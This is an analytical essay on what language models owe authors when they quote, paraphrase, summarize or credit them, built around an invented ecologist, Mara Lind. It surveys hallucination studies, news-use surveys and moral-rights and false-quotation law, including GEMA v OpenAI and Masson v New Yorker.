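# Quoting, paraphrasing and crediting authors: what language models owe the people whose words they report

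## What a language model does when it speaks for an author

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and search engines use them to write short answers above their lists of links. In much of this text, the model reports what other people wrote or said, such as a scientist's findings, a minister's speech or the argument of a book. It may quote the person, restate a passage in other words or summarize a whole book in one line, and it usually names the person. It sometimes gets the words, the meaning or the name wrong.

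When a language model misreports an author's words or views, it misinforms the reader and may also wrong the author. An author here is anyone whose words or views the model reports, including novelists, scientists, journalists and speakers. Copyright law in many countries gives authors a right of integrity, a personal right to object when somebody distorts their work. The question is whether a language model, or the company that runs it, owes authors something similar.

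### One sentence by Mara Lind

An invented ecologist, Mara Lind, writes in a paper: "In the two lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down, though I would not expect this in warmer water." Lind limits her claim to two lakes and doubts that it would hold in warmer ones. Her paper is the source, the text the model reports on. The table shows four things a model can do with her sentence, with a good and a bad example of each.

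| Form | Correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation: words presented as exactly the author's | The trout came back, Lind writes, "though I would not expect this in warmer water." | Lind writes: "Dams kill trout." |
| Paraphrase: a restatement in other words, at about the same level of detail | Trout came back to both of the lakes that Lind examined once the dam had gone, but she doubts that they would do so where the water is warmer. | Trout came back to both of the lakes that Lind examined once the dam had gone, and she has proved that they cannot do so where the water is warmer. |
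| Summary: a shorter account, which must leave things out | After a dam removal, trout returned to two lakes; Lind would not expect it in warmer ones. | Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back. |
| Attribution: saying who wrote or said something | The finding is Mara Lind's. | The finding, credited to another scientist. |

"Dams kill trout" is a fabricated quotation, because the words appear nowhere in Lind's paper. Journalists have already published quotations of this kind under the names of real people. A milder fault is the altered quotation, which changes some of an author's words without notice. "In the lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down" is very close to Lind's sentence, but it omits the word "two" and so loses the warning about how few lakes Lind studied.

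The failed paraphrase turns Lind's doubt into proof. The failed summary is harder to catch, because every summary leaves something out and this one reads like competent work. A town council with a dam in a warm valley could mistake it for Lind's advice. In the last row, the finding is correct, but Lind loses the credit to the other scientist, who never made the claim and might dispute it.

### Where the model's account of Lind comes from

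Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what Mara Lind found out about trout. If the chatbot doesn't run a search, the model has only its training to draw on. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting an enormous quantity of text. Lind's paper may have been part of that text. If it was, the parameters contain a blend of her paper with everything else in the text about trout, dams and the way ecologists write, rather than a copy the model could open and check. People loosely call this blend the model's memory. The model can reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs thousands of times in the training text, such as the opening of a famous speech, but it probably can't do this for one sentence from one ecology paper.

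The user can also paste Lind's paper into the conversation, which makes it part of the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next words. Or the chatbot can run a search, in which software sends a query, fetches pages or extracts, and adds them to the context before the model starts its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 research papers on how to tie a model's text to evidence. They counted 25 approaches that relied on the model's parameters and 126 that brought in outside text. Of the 126, 58% searched before writing and 20% worked from a document the user supplied. In another 18%, the model wrote its answer first and the system then looked for pages to go with it. If such an answer links to Lind's paper, the model wrote the answer without using the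 linked page.

Searching can also introduce errors. The search may return a press release about Lind's paper instead of the paper, and the model may then misreport Lind even though it reports the press release accurately. It may also return an extract that ends just before a qualification beginning with "though". Whatever the search returns, the model still draws on what it learned in training, so an answer can mix what Lind wrote with what papers about dams usually contain, and the reader cannot tell which is which.

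### Why generated text can read like a quotation

A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Suppose the text so far ends with "Mara Lind writes:" and an opening quotation mark. The probable next tokens are those that tend to follow such openings in the training text, in this case something short and confident in the style of a field biologist. The quotation mark is just another token and does not switch the model to copying. If the parameters make Lind's actual words probable enough, the model produces them. Otherwise it produces a plausible sentence that looks the same on the page.

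Exact quotation is demanding because one wrong word spoils it. The probability of reproducing a sentence of *n* tokens exactly is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of the right token given that all the earlier ones were right. Lind's sentence has 23 words. If each counts as one token and we suppose, for illustration, that every factor is 0.98, which would be very accurate for recall from memory, the model would reproduce the whole sentence exactly about 63% of the time. The factors rise when her paper is in the context, because the model can compute each next word from the sentence itself. If they rise to 0.999, the figure is almost 98%, which still leaves an error in about two quotations in a hundred.

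Access to the source helps a model less with summaries than with quotations, because the model has to write a new, shorter sentence instead of copying one. The training text may well contain many more optimistic generalizations about dam removal than careful remarks about two lakes. If so, the model is more likely to write "Removing dams brings trout back", even with Lind's warning in the context.

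Researchers noticed this problem early in automatic summarization, where the model always has the source. As *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) recounts, Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that over 30% of generated summaries contained hallucinated content, which the source did not support. Models have improved a lot since then, but *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) still reports at least one significant issue in almost half of the answers it covers, and serious sourcing problems in a third. For this study, which the European Broadcasting Union ran with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, journalists checked more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers are more than a year old, and the journalists also marked faults such as missing context, so the figures don't show how often a current model would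 misquote Lind. But they make it unlikely that web access alone solves the problem.

### Faithful to Lind, or true of the trout

A report can fail on faithfulness or on factuality. It is faithful if it agrees with its source, even when the source is wrong, and factual if what it states about the world is true.

Suppose later studies find that trout also return after dam removals in warm water. The sentence "Lind found that trout return even in warm water" would then be right about trout, but it would misrepresent Lind, who expected the opposite. Or suppose that a hatchery had been quietly stocking Lind's two lakes, and the old trout never came back. Even a careful paraphrase of what she wrote would then be wrong about the lakes, though it would represent her accurately.

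*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a more formal scheme for summary sentences that go beyond the source. Let D be the source document, E knowledge from outside it, and s a summary sentence. If D implies neither s nor its negation, s is "Out-Dependent" when D and E together support it and "Fabricated" when they don't. In a summary of Lind, the added sentence "trout need cool water" would be Out-Dependent, while "Lind counted the fish for nine years", with no evidence from anywhere, would be Fabricated. The difference matters a good deal to a reader but might matter less to Lind, who wrote neither sentence. The scheme also assumes that D and E never contradict each other, which keeps the labels distinct but excludes the stocked lakes, where the source is mistaken.

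Faithfulness can be defined more or less strictly. An evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" fails this test because findings from two lakes don't entail a general rule about dams. A guideline in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allows a summary sentence to omit some or all specific details and use broader terms if it keeps the original meaning. An annotator who considered the number of lakes and the water temperature details might accept the sentence about Lind.

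Neither test catches the omission in "Trout returned to Lind's two lakes after the dam came down." The source supports every claim in that sentence, but her warning is missing. Checking a summary sentence by sentence finds claims that Lind did not make, but it misses claims of hers that the summary left out.

Once a sentence names the author, the two standards also become hard to separate. "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" makes one claim about trout and another about Lind, and the claim about Lind is false whether or not removing dams brings trout back.

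### How many people read such reports

Far more people see AI summaries in search results than get news from chatbots. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey saw such summaries at least sometimes. 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked in February about reading the summaries rather than just seeing them, and six in ten adults said they read them. According to Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never do.

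Use outside the United States is similar. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search during the previous week. About 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024.

Scientists, the people most likely to ask about Lind, use these tools heavily. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Those scientists had all signed up for the plan, but 冯 (2026), in *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现*, an article in the Chinese science press, describes a broader survey. It drew over 10,400 responses from researchers around the world, nearly half of whom regularly used AI to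 gather information and to edit.

It is harder to establish how many readers go on to the source. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, against 19% from search. Most of that gap exists because only about 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who click through is probably around four or five in ten, based on what people recall of their own habits. That leaves roughly half who mostly accept the chatbot's version without going to the source. In the survey that Simon describes, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers.

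These surveys count AI answers of every kind, so they measure the size of the audience, not how many authors the models misreport. But many in that audience will read the model's sentence about Lind and never read Lind's own work.

### The reader's complaint and the author's

A council that believes "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" may spend public money on a mistake. Lind has a separate complaint, that people now hold her to a claim she took care not to make. Her colleagues may think her careless, and she will probably never learn who read the sentence.

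The two harms usually occur together, and a rule that models must not mislead their readers would deal with both. In odder cases, only the author may be harmed. If trout do return in warm water, the council gets its fish, but Lind is still credited with a prediction that she declined to make. Or a user asks for something punchy that Lind might have said, knowing that the model will make it up. The model hasn't misled that user, but Lind could still object, particularly once the line circulates without the request that produced it.

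The author-integrity norm is a proposed rule that a model must not misreport an author in such cases, because it has a duty to the author as well as to the reader. A sceptic will answer that honesty toward readers already forbids every misreport that matters, so the duty to the author adds nothing. The sceptic is right unless Lind herself has a claim to be reported accurately, even when an error harms no reader.

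## What the moral rights of attribution and integrity protect

Lind may not own the copyright in her paper. Many scientific journals ask authors to sign it over to the publisher, which then decides who may copy the text. In much of the world she would still keep two moral rights, attribution and integrity, because these belong to her personally. The right of attribution lets her insist that the paper carry her name. If the law already treats misreporting as a wrong against the author, it most likely does so through the right of integrity.

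### The elements of Article 6bis

Both rights appear in the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, an international copyright treaty that dates from 1886 and now binds most countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, administers the treaty, whose current text dates from 1979.

Moral rights entered the treaty in 1928, as Article 6bis. At the conference in Rome that year, the French delegates wanted authors to be able to stop every act that harmed their work. The conference agreed on a narrower right to stop acts that would harm the author's honour or reputation. Lawyers from Britain and other common-law countries already knew the ideas of honour and reputation from defamation law.

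An integrity claim requires a work, such as a novel, article, lecture or scientific paper. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts and ideas. Lind's paper is a work, but the return of the trout is a fact and her doubt about warmer water is an idea, so neither is protected. The treaty also excludes the news of the day as such, though a journalist's written account of it can qualify as a work.

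Somebody must then distort, mutilate or modify the work, or take "other derogatory action" in relation to it. Cutting a chapter is a modification. A 1948 conference in Brussels added the phrase about other action, which covers acts that leave the work intact, such as playing an unaltered hymn in a pornographic film. An author complaining about a bad summary would probably have to rely on this phrase, since a summary doesn't change the original. But the act must still relate to the work, and a sentence about what Lind believes may relate only to Lind as a person.

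The last element is prejudice to honour or reputation. Reputation is what other people think of the author. Honour is vaguer and may include the author's own sense of professional dignity. The treaty covers acts that "would be" prejudicial, so an author can object before any damage is done. It does not specify whether the author or a court decides what is prejudicial.

The right of attribution has no such condition, but it also attaches to the work. A scientist who publishes Lind's paper under his own name infringes it. A model that credits her finding to him in its own words probably doesn't, because nobody has published her text without her name, though separate rules on false attribution may apply.

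### Who decides that a change is harmful

Countries choose their own wording and remedies, and they differ a good deal in what they expect an author to prove.

| Country | Rule on integrity | What the author must show | Does it cover Lind's paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Code de la propriété intellectuelle, L121-1: a right to respect for the author's name, authorship and work | An interference with the work; no mention of honour or reputation | Yes |
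| Germany | Urheberrechtsgesetz (UrhG), section 14: the author may forbid distortion or other impairment | That the impairment could endanger the author's legitimate intellectual or personal interests in the work | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA), section 80: a right against "derogatory treatment" by addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation | Distortion, mutilation or other prejudice to honour or reputation | Yes, but it would not cover an article written to report current events |
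| United States | Copyright Act, section 106A: a right against intentional distortion | Prejudice to honour or reputation | No; it covers only paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs, in single copies or small signed editions |

The author's own view matters most in France. When a French television channel planned to show a colourized version of John Huston's black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*, his heirs sued, although an American company owned the copyright. They won without having to prove that colour made anyone think less of Huston. The right never expires, and an author can't sign it away. But French judges still look for a real interference with the work, and in recent years they have given more weight to the artistic freedom of people who adapt it.

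A German judge asks whether a change to a work objectively impairs it and could endanger the author's interests, and then weighs those interests against the other side's. The judge considers the author's feelings, but they are not decisive.

British courts are stricter. In *Confetti Records v Warner Music* (2003), a composer objected to a version of his dance track with an added rap that he thought referred to violence and drugs. The judge decided that even a distortion must harm the composer's honour or reputation, although the wording of section 80 could suggest that distortion alone is enough. He had no evidence of the composer's reputation and would not assume that the rap had damaged it.

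In the United States, moral rights hardly apply to writers. Bambauer and Woods (2024), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, describe how the country joined the Berne Convention in 1989 but insisted that its existing laws already met the moral-rights requirement. Congress then passed the narrow visual-art statute, which most scholars think still falls short of the treaty. American negotiators also kept Article 6bis out of the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, so other countries can't use trade sanctions to enforce it.

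### From cutting a work to summarizing it

None of these integrity rules mentions summaries. Section 12 of Germany's UrhG comes close. It reserves to authors the right to describe their work's contents in public until they have published the work or allowed someone to publish a description. This implies that anyone may describe a published book. Courts decide how far a description can go and whether it has to be accurate. The closest cases range from heavy cutting to a summary in somebody else's words.

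In *Gilliam v American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), the British comedy group Monty Python sued the American network ABC for cutting 24 of the 90 minutes from three half-hour programmes, partly to make room for commercials and partly to remove material it thought offensive. A federal appeals court stopped ABC from showing the edited programmes again. The court acknowledged that American law had no moral rights and relied on two other grounds. ABC had probably exceeded its licence, and it had misrepresented Monty Python's work by broadcasting a mutilated version under the group's name. One judge disagreed with the second ground and thought a disclaimer would have been enough.

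It is doubtful how much of that second ground survives. It rested on federal trademark law, which the US Supreme Court considered in *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* in 2003. Dastar had edited an old Fox television series whose copyright had lapsed, and sold it under its own label without mentioning Fox. Bambauer and Woods explain that the Court refused to let trademark law restore control that had ended with the copyright, and so greatly limited the use of trademark law for claims about credit.

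Even in *Gilliam*, viewers saw the group's own programmes with pieces missing. The Canadian case *Prise de parole v Guérin* (1995) is nearer to a summary because the defendant shortened a text. A schoolbook publisher had printed a heavily abridged version of a novel by Doric Germain without permission. The abridgement infringed copyright, but Germain's integrity claim failed. Canadian law requires prejudice to honour or reputation, and the judge applied a test with a subjective and an objective part. Germain met the subjective part because the cuts had upset him, but he failed the objective part because he had no evidence that anybody thought less of him. He admitted that nobody had ridiculed him or complained to him about the book.

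This test is hard to meet when a chatbot misreports an author. Lind would not know whom to ask, whereas Germain could at least look at the schoolbook and ask teachers about it.

The text at issue in *Microfor v Le Monde* (1987) was even shorter. Microfor, a Quebec company, published an index of French newspaper articles, in print and on computer terminals. One part listed the articles by keyword. Another gave each article's source and a "résumé signalétique", a few lines indicating what the article was about. *Le Monde* sued. France's highest civil court, sitting with all its chambers represented, overturned a ruling in the newspaper's favour. It accepted the summaries as part of a work of information, noting that they consisted only of short quotations and that readers still had to consult the articles.

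The best-known part of that decision is about quotation rather than integrity, and it applies poorly to chatbots. Microfor's users still needed the article because the index gave so little information, but a chatbot's answer often replaces the article because many readers don't click through. Still, the decision shows that a very short account can be lawful in the country where moral rights are strongest, even though it leaves out most of the article.

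In 2010, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in a similar case about Perlentaucher, a website that sold abstracts of newspaper book reviews. The court considered it generally permissible to summarize a text in one's own words. But some abstracts had kept the reviewers' most distinctive phrases, so the court sent the case back to a lower court to compare each abstract with the original review. The dispute was about copying, but it usefully distinguishes summaries in new words from those that keep the reviewer's language, which carry more legal risk the more of it they keep.

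Japan's Supreme Court applied the same idea to integrity in 1998. A critic attacking Katsuichi Honda's book about Vietnam in the magazine *Shokun!* had condensed a 38-line passage into three lines. Honda, a reporter, said this violated the integrity of his book. He lost, even though Japanese law forbids changes made against the author's will, whether or not they harm the author's reputation. The court said a person infringes the right by altering the outward form of a work while keeping the essential features of its expression. Nobody could recognise the expression of the 38 lines in the critic's three, so the right did not apply.

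Honda had also sued for defamation. Whether the critic's three lines represented him correctly mattered only for that claim, not for the integrity claim. The court found that, taken as a whole, the article conveyed the passage accurately enough not to mislead ordinary readers.

A limit of this kind makes sense because critics have to be able to state an author's argument briefly and in unfriendly terms, as Honda's critic did. If the right of integrity covered every account of a book, authors could use it against reviewers who had understood them correctly. But the limit also means that the right does not cover accounts that are wrong.

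### How the limit falls on a model's answers

A model comes closest to infringing when it edits. Suppose a user pastes in Lind's paper and asks for a version a third shorter, and the model returns mostly her sentences, without the clause about warmer water. If the user posts the result under her name, it involves a deletion from her work under British law, much like what happened to Germain's novel. The remaining question would be whether the deletion harmed her, which she might not have to show in France.

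An altered quotation also changes Lind's expression, but only one sentence of it, and a sentence is protected only if it is original enough. Courts have protected passages shorter than her 23 words, but her sentence is plain and factual, and another ecologist with the same findings might have written something very like it. A whole page of close paraphrase that follows her examples and the order of her argument would be stronger ground for a claim.

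An ordinary summary keeps almost none of Lind's expression. "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" shares only a few common words with her paper. When a model fabricates a quotation such as "Dams kill trout", there is no original passage to distort, so authors have to rely on the law on false quotation instead.

A model that keeps 90% of Lind's wording but drops one clause may therefore infringe her right of integrity, while a model that replaces all her wording and reverses her conclusion probably does not, even though it misreports her more badly. Anyone who wants to base an author-integrity norm on this right has to deal with that mismatch, because the norm is about what Lind meant and the right is mostly about how she put it.

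### The songwriters in *GEMA v OpenAI*

A German court has considered a case about a chatbot that altered authors' texts and then named the authors. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, among them "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and who wrote them, with web search switched off. The answers mixed real lines with invented ones. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the chorus word for word and then made up the first verse.

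In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), decided on 11 November, the Munich regional court LG München I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It found that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics and that the answers copied them again. Invented lines in an answer did not excuse the copying as long as the original elements remained recognizable. Four lines of "Männer", 15 words in German, were enough for protection because of their parallel structure and the contrast they draw between outward strength and inner fragility. The court held OpenAI rather than the users responsible because the questions were so simple, but added that this might change if a user provoked the output.

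LG München I also refused to treat the answers as quotations. German law allows quotation for a purpose, such as explaining a statement or defending an opinion, and the court did not think a model could have one. Taken literally, this would also deny the exception to a model's accurate quotations whenever the quoted words are original enough to need it.

One of GEMA's two further claims, made on behalf of the songwriters themselves, was distortion under section 14. GEMA argued that OpenAI had built the distortion in, because its software draws tokens partly at random, so it will sometimes depart from a text that the model has memorized. OpenAI denied that the changes could endanger the songwriters' legitimate interests. The case is the most direct test so far of the right of integrity against a chatbot, but the court left the distortion claim undecided because the copyright claims already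 justified an order against the answers.

The other claim rested on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development. GEMA wanted to stop OpenAI from asserting that the songwriters had written the altered texts. It argued that crediting people with statements they never made is a false assertion of fact. Meese (2025) notes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court dismissed only this part of the complaint.

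Two of the nine songs, "36 Grad" and "Junge", dropped out because ChatGPT had credited them to the bands that perform them, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, and had not named the songwriters as such. This was also a misattribution, but not the one GEMA had complained of.

For the other seven, the court followed a distinction from the Federal Court of Justice. The personality right protects an artist when somebody puts the artist's name on someone else's work, as a forger does with a painting. When somebody distorts the artist's own work, section 14 applies instead. The altered lyrics were still close enough to the originals to be adaptations, so they were altered versions of the songwriters' own works, not other people's works credited to them.

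The court saw no need to extend the personality right to such cases. Naming the songwriters affected only their professional lives, which belong to what German lawyers call the social sphere, where protection is limited. A person can object there if the consequences are severe, such as stigmatization or social exclusion, and the court found no such consequences. Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, also reads the decision as finding that the hallucinated changes did not seriously infringe the social sphere.

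GEMA had a fallback claim under section 13, which lets authors decide whether their work carries their name. The court rejected this too. OpenAI could no longer use the altered lyrics at all, so an order to remove the names would have added nothing. The court explained that such an order makes sense when authors have to tolerate a changed version of their work or are willing to.

The reasoning about the social sphere counts against Lind. A scientist's reputation for careful claims is professional almost by definition, and a colleague who thinks she exaggerates has not excluded her from society. The rest of the decision helps her opponents less than it seems to. The songwriters already had an order against the answers, so they lost little when the court refused the personality claim, and it didn't have to consider an author for whom copyright does nothing. The court also wasn't considering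 a summary, which is neither a damaged version of Lind's paper nor a stranger's paper with her name on it. The remedy in section 13 would be wrong for her anyway, because she wants the finding reported correctly, not her name taken off it.

The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to Hitz, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news item on the music site laut.de about GEMA's later win against the AI music company Suno, confirms that the appeal was still open on 31 July 2026. German appeal courts review only the parts of a judgment that a party challenges, so the Munich court will consider the personality claim only if GEMA challenges that part too.

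### Broad words in Australia, little hope in America

Australia's rule is wider than most. As legal scholar Rita Matulionyte explains in Wolters Kluwer's *The (forgotten) moral rights in the age of AI*, Australian authors have a right of attribution, a right against false attribution and a right of integrity. The right of integrity covers distortion and any other use of a work that is prejudicial to the author's honour or reputation. This wording might cover a damaging summary.

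Matulionyte asks about training, and imagines someone who posts a photograph of a friend on Facebook. A company uses it, without credit, to develop face recognition software, and the police then use the software to arrest the friend at a protest. The photographer strongly opposes such surveillance. Matulionyte thinks the missing credit could quite easily engage the right of attribution. A claim under the right of integrity is harder, because the public is unlikely to think worse of a photographer it has never connected with the software. The photographer might have a stronger claim based on harm to honour, which an Australian federal court interpreted broadly in a case about the song "Love Is in the Air".

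When a summary is misleading, nobody needs to trace Lind's paper through a training set, because the answer gives her name next to a claim she didn't make. Harm to her reputation is also easier to argue. But Matulionyte expects most claims about training to fail for another reason. Australian law has a broad defence of reasonable use, which Parliament included to prevent frivolous claims, and she considers it very likely that courts would apply it. An operator could use the same defence for a summary. Its argument would be good if the summary was fair but much weaker if it wasn't, since it is hard to see how a careless misreport could be reasonable. Matulionyte notes that most countries have no such defence, so the Australian position is a poor guide to France or Germany.

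Bambauer and Woods are pessimistic about any new right in the United States. They see bills in Congress against AI imitations of artists as an attempt to protect attribution and integrity under other names. One of these bills, the NO FAKES Act, would protect a person's image, voice and likeness from near-perfect digital copies. Bambauer and Woods expect the bills to fail because Congress and the courts have rejected moral rights so consistently.

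Their examples from film are persuasive. In 1988, Congress required distributors to label altered versions of certain classic films and to state that the original makers had not taken part, but it repealed the requirement four years later. In 2005, it allowed companies to sell technology that skips scenes a family might find objectionable, despite directors' protests.

American authors sometimes protect a work's integrity through their economic right to control adaptations. Bambauer and Woods describe a church in Texas that staged the musical *Hamilton* without a licence and rewrote some of the lyrics to add Christian themes and remarks against gay people. Its author, Lin-Manuel Miranda, obtained damages and a written apology. This worked because the church had used his actual songs and he controlled the rights. A one-line summary of a paper is not an adaptation, and Lind's publisher may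 hold the rights to hers.

Bambauer and Woods end by recommending arguments about money instead of personality, and trademark law instead of copyright. This advice makes sense for a singer whose voice sells records, but it is of very little use to a scientist whose papers earn her nothing directly.

### The Lind summary, element by element

Suppose a chatbot tells the town council, "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back", and Lind sues the company that runs the chatbot.

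Lind's paper is a work everywhere, but section 106A does not cover that kind of work, so her integrity claim would fail in the United States. In the other countries she would go on to the second element. The company has not altered the paper, and the summary contains none of her phrasing, so she would lose under the Japanese test. A British court would need to find an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation. Lind could argue that the chatbot deleted her warning, but the company would answer that it never reproduced the text from which the warning is supposedly missing. The company might also dispute that an answer to one council is public. In the Munich case, the lyrics counted as publicly available because anyone could retrieve them with a simple question, whereas a misreport in one conversation may never appear again.

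Her best hope is the broad language about "other" derogatory acts, or a French judge who thinks respect for a work includes respect for what it argues. Neither is impossible, but *Microfor* shows that even French law leaves considerable room for short accounts. A court that accepted her argument would also have to explain why the right of integrity doesn't cover hostile reviews. The obvious answer would be that the account of her work was false, but relying on falsehood would make the right more like defamation.

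If she got past this, she would have a reasonable case on harm. Ecologists judge one another partly by how well their claims fit their data, so she could call colleagues to testify that a scientist who made this claim would look careless. That is better evidence than Germain had for his novel. In most of these countries, though, she would probably lose earlier, on the second element.

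## Quotation: the author's exact words

People in the United States and Germany have been able to sue over false quotations for decades, without having to show that anyone damaged a work. The right of integrity, by contrast, does not cover a fabricated quotation such as "Dams kill trout".

### What quotation marks promise

In the 1980s the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the writer Janet Malcolm over quotations in a *New Yorker* article about him. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that readers normally take quotation marks to mean they are reading the speaker's own words, not the writer's interpretation. Direct quotation gives a statement more authority and lets readers judge the speaker for themselves.

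Context can show readers that words in quotation marks aren't exact. Nobody takes the dialogue in a historical novel for a transcript, and the Court mentioned a television reviewer whose printed conversation was obviously imaginary. But when a chatbot uses quotation marks in answering a question about what Lind found, the reader has no reason to doubt that the quoted words are exact.

Such an answer states as fact that the words are exact and that they are Lind's. It also implies that they mean roughly what they meant in her paper. A quotation can therefore fail in four ways.

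A model may fabricate a quotation, like "Dams kill trout", or alter the author's words, as in "The trout returned to the lakes I studied, though I doubt they would in warmer water". It may also attribute real words to the wrong speaker. Suppose Lind's introduction quotes another ecologist's claim, "Every dam removal helps trout", in order to disagree with him. A model that presents this line as Lind's attributes to her an opinion she rejects, even though it has copied the words accurately.

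Finally, a quotation may use only Lind's words but cut them so that their meaning changes. Every word of "In the two lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down" is hers, but the quotation ends with a full stop where she wrote a comma and went on to give a warning.

### Tidied speech, translation and ellipsis

Requiring an exact match is reasonable when quoting a printed paper but too strict when quoting speech. People talk in fragments, and a reporter has to supply the punctuation. Sometimes a speaker says one name and obviously means another. Even Masson accepted that a journalist may correct grammar. The press lawyer James Goodale, writing about the case in the New York Law Journal, thought that most journalists change quotations much of the time, without malice.

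Justice Byron White, who disagreed with part of the *Masson* ruling, rightly replied that a writer who isn't sure of the words can leave out the quotation marks. His point is even stronger for a language model quoting printed text, which has no stumbles to tidy. When quoting a transcript of a talk, a model could reasonably drop an "um" or a repeated word, since readers expect that much. It doesn't need to change more, because it can always paraphrase.

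A translated quotation fails the exact-match test. The English version of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980), a German ruling on false quotation, has the novelist Heinrich Böll speaking of "residues of rotting power". Böll used German words, and somebody else chose the English ones. Readers accept this when they know they are reading a translation. A model is more likely to mislead them when it translates a quotation back into its original language. If it finds Lind's statement only in a German press release and turns it back into English, it may quote her as saying "In both of the lakes I examined, the trout came back". An English reader would have no reason to suspect that Lind's own English sentence is different.

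An ellipsis shows readers that words are missing but not whether they matter. "The trout returned after the dam came down …" marks the cut but leaves out the warning. Malcolm's article had a cut of this kind. The Sigmund Freud Archives had dismissed Masson as projects director, and he told her how its head, Kurt Eissler, had urged him to keep quiet about it. On the tape, Masson said Eissler had argued that silence was honourable, that it would save face and that Masson might even get his job back. Masson commented that Eissler "had the wrong man". Of these arguments, the article kept only the one about honour, so Masson appeared to be refusing to do the honourable thing.

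A direct quotation reproduces the author's words in their original order. The writer marks anything omitted, inserted or translated, and makes no omission that changes the meaning of the rest. When transcribing speech, the writer may leave out the speaker's stumbles.

### *Masson* and the material change

Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews with Masson. Six passages she published as his words were not on the tapes in that form. She denied inventing anything and said some conversations were not recorded. But the Supreme Court was only deciding whether the case should go to a jury, so it had to assume Masson was right about what he had said.

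Because Masson was a public figure, American law required him to prove that Malcolm had defamed him with a statement she knew to be false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was false. He argued that a writer who knows a person didn't say the quoted words knows that the quotation is false, unless the only changes are corrections of grammar.

The Court disagreed and decided that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Libel law compensates people for damage to their reputation and has always overlooked slight inaccuracies. In the Court's view, a changed quotation that means the same as the original does no such damage.

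The Court found that five of the six passages could go to a jury. The exception was Masson's explanation for taking the middle name Moussaieff. Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better", but on the tape he said he "just liked it", and the Court found this difference immaterial. Malcolm also quoted him as saying that he didn't know why he had ended a lecture with a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis. On the tape, he said he had included it because he believed it. The Court thought this difference might injure a scholar's reputation, and a jury could find it material. In another passage, Masson called himself "an intellectual gigolo" in the eyes of his senior colleagues, but on the tape he said he was "much too junior" to be seen with them.

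The Court also described two ways a fabricated quotation can injure someone. It may contain a false claim, such as an official's confession to a crime, or it may make the speaker look bad whether or not the content is true. The Court's example of the second was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented the quotation, it could have hurt Lennon's reputation even if the Beatles really were more popular.

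The lower courts had protected altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of ambiguous remarks. The Supreme Court rejected this protection because it would let journalists quote people as saying things they had not said, without fear of liability. The Court kept the protection only for writers who describe an ambiguous source in their own words.

White thought the majority had confused whether a quotation was knowingly false with whether it harmed the person quoted. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". On the assumed facts, Malcolm wrote that Masson had said certain words and knew that he hadn't, which is a knowing falsehood by any definition. If she had falsely quoted him as saying that he wore contact lenses, that would be a knowing falsehood too, but he would still lose because nobody would think less of him for it.

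White's approach is better for a rule about language models. Whether a quotation is exact is a separate question from how much harm it does, and is much easier to answer. The majority had a good reason to combine the two questions, since it wanted to protect reporters who work from hurried notes against ruinous lawsuits, but a developer deciding how a model should quote doesn't have that problem.

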